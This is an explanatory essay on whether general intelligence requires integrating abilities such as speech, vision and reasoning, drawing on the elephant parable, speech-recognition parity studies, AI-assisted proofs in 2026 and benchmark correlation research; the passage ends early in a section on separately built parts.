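# Integrated systems and component capabilities: must an AI system combine speech, vision and reasoning to count as intelligent?

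## What is the argument that the parts of intelligence are not intelligence?

A long-running argument holds that intelligence consists of many abilities working together, so a machine does not become intelligent by mastering one ability, however completely. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have mostly worked on one ability at a time, such as understanding speech, recognising objects, proving theorems or making plans, and machines now outdo most people at several of these.

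A geometry lesson shows the contrast behind the argument. A transcription program can turn everything the teacher says into text, as it would a shopping list, but it does nothing further with the text. A classic theorem prover takes a statement written in symbols and searches for a chain of permitted steps that leads to it from the axioms, but somebody first has to notice the problem and write it in symbols. Now suppose the teacher points at the board and asks a student why the two marked angles must be equal. The student hears the question, finds the marks, sees that two of the lines are parallel, remembers a theorem about parallel lines and answers. The student needs the diagram to know which angles the teacher means, and needs the question to know which of the dozens of facts in the diagram matter. If the reasoning goes wrong, the student can look again or ask the teacher to repeat the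 question.

A speech transcriber and a theorem prover running side by side will not answer a teacher's question. Adding an image-labeling program does not help unless something passes results back and forth between the programs.

### Parts, wholes and general intelligence

A *component capability* is skill at one subtask, such as transcribing speech, recognising objects or proving theorems, measured on its own. *Integration* is the joining of several abilities so that each can use what the others produce during the same task, as the student's hearing and sight do. A *pipeline* is a looser arrangement in which separate programs run in sequence, each passing its finished output to the next. If the transcriber at the start of a pipeline writes "angels" for "angles", no later program can make it process the audio again.

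Some writers call both arrangements integration. The *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a research plan from the US Computing Research Association, lists two approaches to "integrated intelligence". One is to find a small set of basic operations from which many abilities can arise, and the other is to combine abilities that teams developed independently. Combining abilities in this way may produce only a pipeline.

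A *modality* is a kind of input or output, such as text, sound or images. A *multimodal model* is a single trained model that takes in or produces more than one modality.

*General intelligence* is the ability to do well across the wide range of mental tasks that people can do, including new ones. In a machine, it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions differ, and George Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lack essential faculties by others. That month the head of the chip maker NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and the president of OpenAI, speaking of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association, points out that neither man named a definition or a test.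 Four academics, two of them philosophers, argued more carefully in a *Nature* commentary the same year that generally intelligent machines already exist by reasonable standards, as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

Musser also distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic but does nothing else. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word in a text, were barely articulate, but users could ask them about almost anything. The argument about parts concerns breadth, so it can hold even if a machine is superhuman at one thing.

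### How the field came apart

AI took its name from the proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. As Datta (2016) recalls in *The Elusive Quest for Intelligence in Artificial Intelligence*, the project started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The conjecture covers the whole of intelligence, but it also suggests a way to divide the work, since each feature would have its own precise description and could be given to a separate team.

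Bibel argues in *On a scientific discipline once named AI* that the founders meant to create a single discipline on the scale of physics or biology, and that AI now shares its research interests with at least half a dozen other disciplines. The historian Pamela McCorduck described how vision, robotics and language broke away into subfields. Gerard Wolff quotes her account in *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may solve them* (2021) and *The SP theory of intelligence* (2015). The 2015 work also includes her verdict that each subfield soon settled for "smaller, more modest, and measurable advances" while the founders' hope of a general machine intelligence dwindled. Wolff also quotes a complaint that experts in the different senses don't read one another's journals or go to one another's conferences.

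There were decent reasons for the split. Sound waves, photographs and logical formulas call for different mathematics and different data, and a small problem with a clear score lets a team find out whether this year's program beats last year's. Speech researchers, for example, settled on the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

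Vision researchers counted how often a program's label for a picture matched a human one. Theorem provers competed to solve the most problems from a shared library within a time limit, and planning programs competed to find short routes to a stated goal. Each score works for its own task but measures nothing else. A speech recogniser loses no marks for being unable to see. Nor does it lose extra marks for an error that reverses the meaning of a sentence. Writing "can" for "can't" counts as one substitution, the same as writing "a" for "the".

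By the 2000s some senior figures thought that the division of AI into specialties had gone too far. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Ronald Brachman (2006) discussed the common view that AI had turned from a unified field into a loose set of specialties with little interest in one another, which he qualified with "to the extent that this is true". He worried that such a field has no place for studying how components interact, components that he said "individually in isolation are not intelligent but, when working together, yield intelligent behavior".

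### Four claims

Brachman's phrase is a fair statement of the argument, and it contains more than one idea. Components are not intelligent alone; they become so by working together. The phrase leaves open which components a system needs, and whether they must all sit in the same machine. Taken apart, the argument comes to four claims:

- The *insufficiency claim*: skill at one subtask does not show general intelligence.
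- The *one-system claim*: a single system must have all the abilities, and several systems with one ability each do not count.
- The *joint-use claim*: the system must be able to use its abilities together on one task.
- The *modality claim*: sight and hearing must be among the abilities.

The insufficiency claim is that transcribing speech very well does not show that a program is generally intelligent. The other three claims state requirements, and none of them follows from the insufficiency claim. Similarly, a good sense of smell is not enough to make someone a cook, but whether a cook needs one is a separate question that takes different evidence to settle. So even if everyone agrees that speech recognition is not enough for intelligence, it takes a further argument to show that an intelligent machine must recognise speech.

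Many people hold the insufficiency claim and go little or no further. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, for example, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that excellent performance on one type of task gives no warrant for assuming broad abilities beyond it. A self-driving car shown a chessboard could not submit a valid move, and the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not list the parts that a general intelligence must have. In their view, general intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of setting. It comes in degrees along a great many dimensions, and they see no non-arbitrary way to add these up. They also point out that AI systems are often *jagged*, meaning far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others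 that seem no harder, and that a silly mistake on an easy task does not by itself prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the claim that component abilities are not sufficient for intelligence to warn about AI forecasts. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which her first fallacy about AI is the belief that narrow systems lie on a continuum with general ones, so that progress at chess, for instance, counts as progress toward everyday human intelligence.

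Someone can accept all this and still reject the one-system claim. A hospital treats patients although no one person on its staff can read scans, set bones, mix anaesthetics and keep the accounts. If a collection of narrow programs together did the work of a mind, one might call the collection intelligent and not much care that each program was narrow. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a sharper example, the Tines from a novel by Vernor Vinge. Each Tine person is a pack of animals. An onlooker would see four wolves walking near each other and could hold a conversation with them, though each animal alone is about as clever as a wolf. The post objects that a certain definition of AGI would exclude a similar AI system, one with four easily separable parts that are each stupid alone but together produce thoughts much like ours. One could defend the one-system claim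 by counting the pack as one system, since its members are in constant touch. But then any set of programs that cooperates closely enough also counts as one system, and the claim excludes much less than it seemed to.

Similarly, a system could satisfy the one-system claim without satisfying the joint-use claim. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends a picture of AGI as an "archipelago" of specialised experts, with millions of modules in one system, including one that diagnoses retinal diseases, one that optimises supply chains and one that parses legal documents. Each module relies on stored patterns and special-purpose rules. The paper argues that Garry Kasparov's chess and a surgeon's skill also rest on a huge store of specialised knowledge. Since everybody calls those intelligent, it would be inconsistent not to call a machine with the same structure intelligent.

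Kasparov's example gives this view weak support, because his specialised skill at chess belonged to a man who could also hear a reporter's question about a game, look at the position and explain the move. An archipelago of separate abilities has trouble with tasks that need several of them at once. The eye module and the legal module, for example, each have half of what it takes to decide whether the diagnosis in a patient's file gives grounds for a claim under an insurance policy. A defender can add a module for that combination, but a hundred abilities make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a million modules make about 500 billion pairs. At some point it is more efficient to let the abilities use one another's results, as the joint-use claim requires. Wolff states this requirement in a strong form, writing that combining different aspects of intelligence and kinds of knowledge "in any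 combination" appears essential to any system intended to achieve AGI. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, likewise counts as general intelligences those beings that integrate material across different senses and subjects and respond flexibly to new situations.

None of this requires sight or hearing. A system that worked only in text could satisfy the joint-use claim by drawing on law, medicine and arithmetic in a single answer, but it would fail the modality claim. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes roughly this position in Musser's article. He dates AGI to the arrival of machines with language, and suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it enables a much broader range of abilities. His reason is that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world.

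If he is right, the insufficiency claim holds only for subtasks that a system can master without the rest of the mind, such as transcription. It would fail for a subtask so demanding that nothing could master it without acquiring the other abilities. Language in people is not such a subtask, since some people who lose speech to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate linguistic and reasoning abilities so cleanly. His example does not refute the original point about speech recognisers and theorem provers, but it does show that the phrase "one subtask" can mislead, because predicting text sounds narrow and turned out not to be.

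The modality claim has its own supporters. Wolff quotes a list of the key abilities of a successful AI system, which he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and which includes perception, vision, speech recognition and action. But a list of useful abilities does not show that a system lacking one of them cannot be intelligent. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) attributes the present limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and their apparent lack of awareness. Those requirements go beyond the modality claim, since a program with a camera and a microphone still has no body.

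### The blind men and the elephant

The argument usually comes with a very old Indian story about blind people and an elephant, which has Buddhist, Jain and Hindu versions. One of the oldest is in the Udāna, a collection of the Buddha's sayings. In John Ireland's translation, on the website Access to Insight, a king has a man gather everyone in the town of Savatthi who was born blind and show them an elephant. The man presents a different part to each group, each time announcing, "This is an elephant." When the king asks what an elephant is like, those who felt the head say it is like a water jar, those who felt the ear a winnowing basket, the tusk a ploughshare, the foot a post, and the tuft of the tail a broom. They start fighting with their fists, which delights the king. The Buddha uses the story to describe wandering holy men who quarrel over whether the world is eternal.

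As the story spread, its moral changed. *The Blind Men and the Elephant*, by the folklorist D. L. Ashliman (2014), collects several versions. In the Persian poet Sanai's version, the blind are the people of an entire city, "no mind knew the whole", and the lesson is that human beings cannot know the essence of God. In the Hindu teacher Ramakrishna's version, a passer-by settles the dispute by explaining that the elephant's legs are like pillars, its belly is like a jar and its ears are like winnowing fans, and that "the elephant itself is a combination of all these". The version most English readers know is by the nineteenth-century American poet John Godfrey Saxe. In it, six learned men of "Indostan" take the animal for a wall, a spear, a snake, a tree, a fan and a rope, and the moral is about theologians, who argue over an elephant that none of them has seen.

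AI researchers have used the story several times, for different purposes. James Hendler, in an editorial for the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, applied it to how the field is organised. He warned that splitting into ever smaller and often competing societies might bring local benefits, but that for the field as a whole and its future funding it was "the kiss of death". He wanted the subfields to break down the walls between them and find out what the "intelligent systems elephant" is really like, without forming yet another new community to do so.

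*Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (Aaron Sloman, 2001) applies the parable of the blind men and the elephant to theories of emotion. Psychologists and AI researchers disagreed about what an emotion is, and Sloman thought that most of them had studied only some types of emotion, like the men who feel an ear or a leg. He proposed that they stop arguing over which description is right and work out the whole design that produces all of these states. AI researchers call a fixed design for a whole mind, with its memories, its processing cycle and the links between perception, reasoning and action, a *cognitive architecture*. Datta retells Saxe's poem about the blind men to discuss the word "intelligence". He writes that people define it according to their professional bias, and that "intelligence is not a point".

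In each of these uses, the blind men stand for people, whether research communities, theorists or anyone offering a definition. To apply the story to a speech recogniser or a theorem prover, one has to recast it in one of two ways. A program's test result can stand for the hand that touches the elephant, which makes the story about evidence and a warning against inferring the whole from one touch. Or the program itself can stand for the trunk, which makes the story about how the whole consists of its parts, as Ramakrishna's passer-by explained.

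Read as a story about evidence, the parable of the blind men and the elephant supports the insufficiency claim. The blind men's reports are accurate as far as they go. An elephant's foot is like a post, and a low word error rate does mean that a program transcribes well. The mistake is to take an accurate report about one part as a description of the whole animal. In the Udāna, the man who holds out a tail and calls it an elephant makes this mistake. AI has had a similar problem. Sloman recalls Drew McDermott's old complaint about programmers who used words like "goal", "plan" and "learn" merely because their programs contained procedures or variables with those names.

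This reading holds only when testers don't know which abilities usually occur together. The blind men went wrong because they had never come across an elephant. A zookeeper who touched the trunk in the dark would name the animal at once. People who test other people are in something like the zookeeper's position. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points to research that explains general intelligence in humans through abilities that strengthen one another, so that a person who is good at one kind of mental task tends to be good at others. A teacher can therefore reasonably guess from a pupil's vocabulary that the pupil will reason well. Nobody has the same long experience with a new kind of machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests, on which language models already score above the human average. Puzzle-solving may go along with wider abilities in humans, but that is little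 evidence that it does so in anything else. The insufficiency claim could therefore weaken for machines. If the abilities of some family of AI systems regularly rose and fell together, one good score would become evidence about the others.

The elephant story works much less well as an account of composition. An elephant that has lost its tail is still an elephant, and most female Asian elephants have no visible tusks. At least three of the nine parts in the Udāna (the tusk, the tail and the tail's tuft) are therefore dispensable, but the head is not. The modality claim depends on whether sight and hearing are more like the head or the tail, and the story doesn't help answer that.

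The elephant story also gives little support to the claim that the parts must be used together. Nine parts laid out on a stable floor are not an elephant either, because they lack the blood, nerves and muscle that connect them. No one in the story touches those connections, so a reader who finds a lesson about integration in it is supplying that lesson. The comparison is also misleading because a severed trunk does nothing without the rest of the body, while a transcription program works by itself. That is why AI could divide into subfields and still produce useful things in each.

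Another difficulty is that the men in the story cannot see, yet nobody who hears it doubts that they are intelligent. Although they are wrong about elephants, each man hears the king's question, recalls what he felt, searches his memory of jars, ploughs and brooms for a match, and puts the result into words. This is very close to what the student does in the geometry lesson, with touch in place of sight, and it would satisfy the joint-use claim. The story is therefore a poor argument that an intelligent system must have vision, even without considering what the abilities of real blind people show about perception.

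The blind men in the parable of the elephant might have identified the animal by combining their reports. They describe a body like a storeroom, feet like posts, a plough pole at one end and a broom at the other, and someone who had heard travellers' tales could name the animal from that. Ramakrishna's passer-by more or less does. In the Udāna and in Saxe's poem, the men fail because they all talk without combining what they know. This counts against the strict claim that intelligence requires a single system, because the men together had all the knowledge they needed. It also shows that combining takes work. Somebody has to realise that the reports concern one animal and fit them together, and it helps if that person can ask the man at the leg to reach a little higher. A pipeline in which each program hands on a finished report doesn't allow such requests.

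Every version also assumes that there is one elephant and that the narrator knows what it looks like. Saxe could write his moral because he knew. Nobody has that knowledge of intelligence, and some writers doubt that it is a single thing. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) raises the possibility that the rival definitions answer different questions that happen to share a word. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that the evidence about general intelligence comes at several levels of description, each with its own vocabulary, and that these levels are not just different views of one underlying computational fact. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that sight, speech comprehension and verbal puzzle-solving belong to any unified thing outside our theories.

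Sloman had already partly conceded this in 2001. After urging researchers to describe the whole elephant, he added that there was unfortunately more than one, because the design of a mind varies between species and machines, and within one person between infancy and adulthood. He still wanted to study complete designs, and in his 2002 lecture slides, *Architectures for Emotional Animals and Machines*, he recommends comparing many of them: human adults, children, dogs, rats and fleas.

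## What does success at speech recognition or theorem proving show about a system?

Speech recognition and theorem proving are the usual examples behind the insufficiency claim, which holds that skill at one subtask does not show general intelligence. Machines now transcribe some recordings as well as people do, and in 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The claim therefore no longer has to rest on imagined machines, because we can look at what else these systems were able to do.

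### Transcribing telephone calls

In October 2016 a team at Microsoft announced that its software recognised the words in a telephone conversation as well as professional transcribers did. The team's paper, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), used a standard test from 2000 with two parts of about 21,000 words each. In the Switchboard part, pairs of people who have just met discuss a set topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

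To get a human score for comparison, the researchers added the test calls, without comment, to one week's batch of the recordings that a commercial firm regularly transcribed for Microsoft. One transcriber typed up each call, and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. The transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the software. The software's lead on Switchboard was roughly twenty words over the whole test.

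IBM researchers doubted the human figures. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three people independently transcribe the same calls and a fourth, more senior transcriber check each version. The best of the three did much better than Microsoft's transcribers on the CallHome calls, mainly by leaving out fewer words.

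| Who transcribed | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers, Xiong and colleagues | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Software, Xiong and colleagues | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best transcriber, Saon and colleagues | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Software, Saon and colleagues | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations, so the software had been trained on most of the voices it was tested on. They thought parity with human transcribers was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. In August 2017 Microsoft announced an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's best human transcriber.

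Even the human error rate is imprecise. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that people also wrote the reference transcripts. Conversational speech has no other standard of correctness, so some of what counts as human error is one listener disagreeing with another about a mumbled word.

The software produced only a string of words. Its most frequent mistake was to write the equivalent of "uh-huh" when a speaker said "uh". It did this 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, while human transcribers did so five and four times, respectively. "Uh-huh" invites the other person to go on, while "uh" means that the speaker hasn't finished. Xiong and colleagues suspected that inconsistent labels in the training data caused the confusion, which added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, so the example is only weak evidence. But the word error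 rate counts this mistake like any other wrong word, even though it would make anyone following the conversation lose track of whose turn it was.

In 2016, Geoffrey Zweig, who managed Microsoft's speech group, said that "the next frontier is to move from recognition to understanding". Harry Shum, the executive in charge of the company's AI research, expected that computers would take much longer to understand the real meaning of what people said.

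Besides the networks that analysed sound, the team used small networks that predicted which word was likely to come next, or which had come before. Adding these word predictors to one of the sound networks cut the Switchboard error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%. Large language models grew out of the same idea of predicting the next word, but were trained on far more text and developed much broader abilities. The transcription system's word error rate did not indicate that one of its methods could lead to this.

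By 2026, short clips of spoken English no longer separated the best speech recognisers well, so testing had moved to harder recordings. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, describes a public ranking called the Open ASR Leaderboard, which adds long recordings and five other European languages for this reason. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tests recognisers on accented speech, emotional speech, speech over noise or music, and natural conversation, all of which are known to make them less accurate. Microsoft's 2017 announcement had already listed noise and accents among the unsolved problems. Speech recognition is therefore still imperfect, but the claim that it is insufficient for intelligence does not depend on the remaining errors, because even a recogniser that made no mistakes would produce only a transcript.

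### From the Logic Theorist to the Riemann hypothesis

Machine theorem proving is as old as AI. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved, searching for axioms and earlier theorems that would yield it. The program dealt only with the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

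Forty years later a program solved a problem that people had failed to solve. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The first two say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + behaves like "or" and n like "not". The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the question without success. In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, found a proof that the three equations suffice, after a search of about eight days. EQP derived equations from other equations. It could not have read Robbins's question in English, and McCune had to supply it in symbols.

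The Logic Theorist and EQP are easy to classify because they were built to prove theorems and did nothing else, but the systems behind the results of 2026 are harder.

The Decoder (May 2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The proof alone does not show how broad the model's abilities were, and outsiders could not test it on other work because it was internal.

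The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, was proved in early November 2026. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that a startup called Physical Superintelligence found the proof with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. This is a mixed case because the model came from a general-purpose developer but ran inside a specialised *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has certified the proof, and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

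A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, came on November 20. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it working with Claude, the company's large language model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code and that, by the next day, independent mathematicians had checked all the steps with several proof checkers.

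Claude is a general model that people use to hold conversations, write software and summarise documents, and Anthropic did not build it as a theorem prover. Alpöge, an expert, worked on the proof with Claude, so it shows what the pair could do more clearly than what Claude could do alone. Nobody can yet read the argument, either. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The theorem is true, but a teacher who asked why would not get a usable answer from this proof, which shows that proving and explaining are separate skills even within mathematics.

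### One feat, two kinds of system

Suppose that EQP and a general model both prove the same theorem. The proof is equally good in both cases, yet it tells an observer different things about the two systems. A rule from probability theory shows why:

odds of generality after the feat = odds before × (chance of the feat if the system is general ÷ chance of the feat if it is not)

A program built to prove theorems is about as likely to succeed at it with wider ability as without, because its makers aimed at that result. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and success barely changes the odds that the program has wider ability. The same is true of transcription software. The case against the theorem prover EQP is stronger, because it could only take in questions about equations, and no proof could make up for that limitation.

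Success at theorem proving can be strong evidence of broad reasoning ability if nobody rebuilt the model for that task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with broad reasoning ability would find some proof 30% of the time, and a model that only repeats well-practised patterns would find it 3% of the time. The broad reasoner is then ten times as likely to find the proof. An observer who initially gave the model a 20% chance of being a broad reasoner (odds of 1 to 4) should raise that to about 71% (odds of 10 to 4) if the model finds the proof.

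That jump shrinks if the developer trained the model intensively on similar problems. If such training raises the second chance from 3% to 20%, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the observer ends at about 27%. Companies do train general models intensively on mathematics and programming, so knowing that a model is general is not enough. The observer also needs to know how much of the training resembled the feat, and outsiders rarely know this.

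When a general model proves a theorem, the proof is only part of the evidence about the model. The same model can also draft a letter and find the error in a spreadsheet, which shows its breadth. The proof shows that at least one of its abilities is very advanced. For the theorem prover EQP, the proof was all the evidence there was. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* makes a similar comparison with AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go, but asking it to do anything else made no sense.

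### Does one skill predict others?

The rule above depends on how often one ability comes with others. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that abilities come together quite reliably in people. Scores on two mental tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line. A *general factor*, one number per person that statisticians extract from all the scores, accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people's scores.

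Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in machines. They started with 3,862 language models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They compared the models on 12 written tests, including arithmetic word problems, law and ethics, medicine, history and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores. On this measure, abilities are more strongly related in language models than in people.

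Ilić and Gignac offered some ordinary explanations for part of this: models don't get tired or distracted, the tests had many questions, and none covered spatial ability. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence.

Later work has found much the same. Epoch AI, a research group, compared 17 benchmarks, which are sets of scored questions or tasks. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the differences.

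These figures need discounting because newer language models are mostly larger, better trained and better at everything, so a table that mixes old and new models will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Similarly, spelling ability correlates strongly with shoe size among children aged five to fifteen, because older children spell better and have bigger feet. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own numbers. When Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time, the share that the general factor explained fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

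Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, concluded that the dominant factor in analyses of language model benchmark scores appears to be a proxy for the model's scale. When Kearns used a statistical model that accounts for scale separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on scale. The correlations between scores are still real, but this result suggests that they reflect how much computing and data went into a model more than a single mental ability.

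Krakauer also reports that the general factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the differences among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

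After removing the general factor, Krakauer also found that most pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. This average isn't evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another, because the arithmetic produces it without any trade-off. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it forces the leftovers for each model to sum to roughly zero, and five quantities that sum to zero must have an average correlation of about −0.25. Which pairs stay positive may still be informative.

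Epoch AI's post on "Claudiness" gives two explanations for the general factor, the tendency of scores on different tests to rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives every score, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for each one. Both explanations predict roughly the same pattern of scores. Epoch AI also found a small second factor that mostly picked out Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It took this as slight evidence for the contingent world. About a year later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have invested in mathematics, or a general improvement may have made Claude better at mathematics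 too, and test scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Whether success at one task is enough to show intelligence depends partly on why a language model's abilities tend to improve together. If they share an underlying cause, a high score on one difficult test is good evidence about the model's other abilities, but if they improve together only because developers choose to invest in all of them, the score is evidence only about where the developer spent money.

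In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell writes that for people one kind of skill can often predict similar skills, but that "this is not the case in the jagged landscape of AI". One of her examples is a maths problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count. Apple researchers found that several models did dramatically worse on a set of problems like this when the problems included an irrelevant detail. Those models are now old, but Mitchell says such failures have persisted as systems have improved.

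Mitchell and the correlation studies can both be right, because correlations ignore how high the scores are. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 on picture puzzles, the correlation between the two tests is a perfect 1, and the models rank in the same order on both. All three are also badly jagged, scoring 60 points lower on the puzzles. So mathematics scores can predict which model is better at something else without reliably predicting whether any of them can do it.

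Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They also gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, adapted versions of psychological tests for people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet, so a good player avoids boxes that cannot contain it. The researchers showed each model the full history of its moves, so it didn't have to remember them. The best models matched or beat people when they were given the boxes as text. When they were given only pictures of the harder version, several models scored close to zero, while eleven people averaged 0.878 out of 1 from memory alone. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text contained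 no new information.

None of these studies included a speech recogniser or a theorem prover like EQP, either of which would have scored zero on most of the tests. The correlations come from language models trained on broadly similar text. Among these models, as among people, a high score gives some information about other abilities. The correlations give no reason to credit a transcription program with general ability.

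### Do the critics move the goalposts?

Defenders of AI have long objected to arguments like the insufficiency claim. They complain that people say a task requires real intelligence until a machine does it, then decide that it never did. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we redefine "real intelligence" in this way so that it still sets humans apart. Deni Ellis Béchard's *Scientific American* article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. Chess lost its standing as a sign of thought after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, by getting judges in text conversations to take it for a person, the result received little news coverage.

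Some of these changes of mind were reasonable. Before Deep Blue, one could sensibly believe that playing chess at Kasparov's level required being clever at much else, since every known player that strong was human. Deep Blue was a counterexample, so people had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. The same was true of transcription after 2016 and proofs about equations after EQP, because engineers had shown a narrow way to achieve each result. Breadth had been part of the goal since the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth project, which included every aspect of learning and intelligence.

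But it is fair to complain that critics are raising the bar when they do so without pointing to a narrow route by which the system could have succeeded. In November 2025 Béchard could still cite a Stanford report stressing that complex reasoning remained a challenge for AI. A year later Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A critic who replies that mathematics is just another subtask needs to explain how a system with no wider ability could have done that. Nobody has built a specialised theorem prover like EQP that proves the Riemann hypothesis. A critic can still answer that training on huge numbers of mathematical problems is itself a narrow route. That answer can be tested, because if it is right, the model's skill should stop abruptly where its training did.

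Béchard adds that people are uneven too, and that machines look uneven partly because we measure them against ourselves. This is true of knowledge, since most people know a lot about their own trade and little about others, but it is less true of basic skills. In the box-searching test, Haznitrama and colleagues found that human scores clustered near the top, while the ten models' scores on the picture versions ranged from 0 to 1.

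## Why did researchers expect separately built parts not to add up?

From the 1970s on, several well-known researchers expected that building each skill separately and connecting them at the end would not produce general intelligence, however good the individual parts became. They thought that much of intelligence lies in how abilities affect one another, which a team working on one ability has little reason to study.

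### Findings that did not accumulate

An early version of this worry concerned psychology. Allen Newell, one of the creators of the Logic Theorist, commented on the papers at a symposium of experimental psychologists. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he called the papers exceptionally good but doubted that any number of similar papers would add up to a science of the mind.

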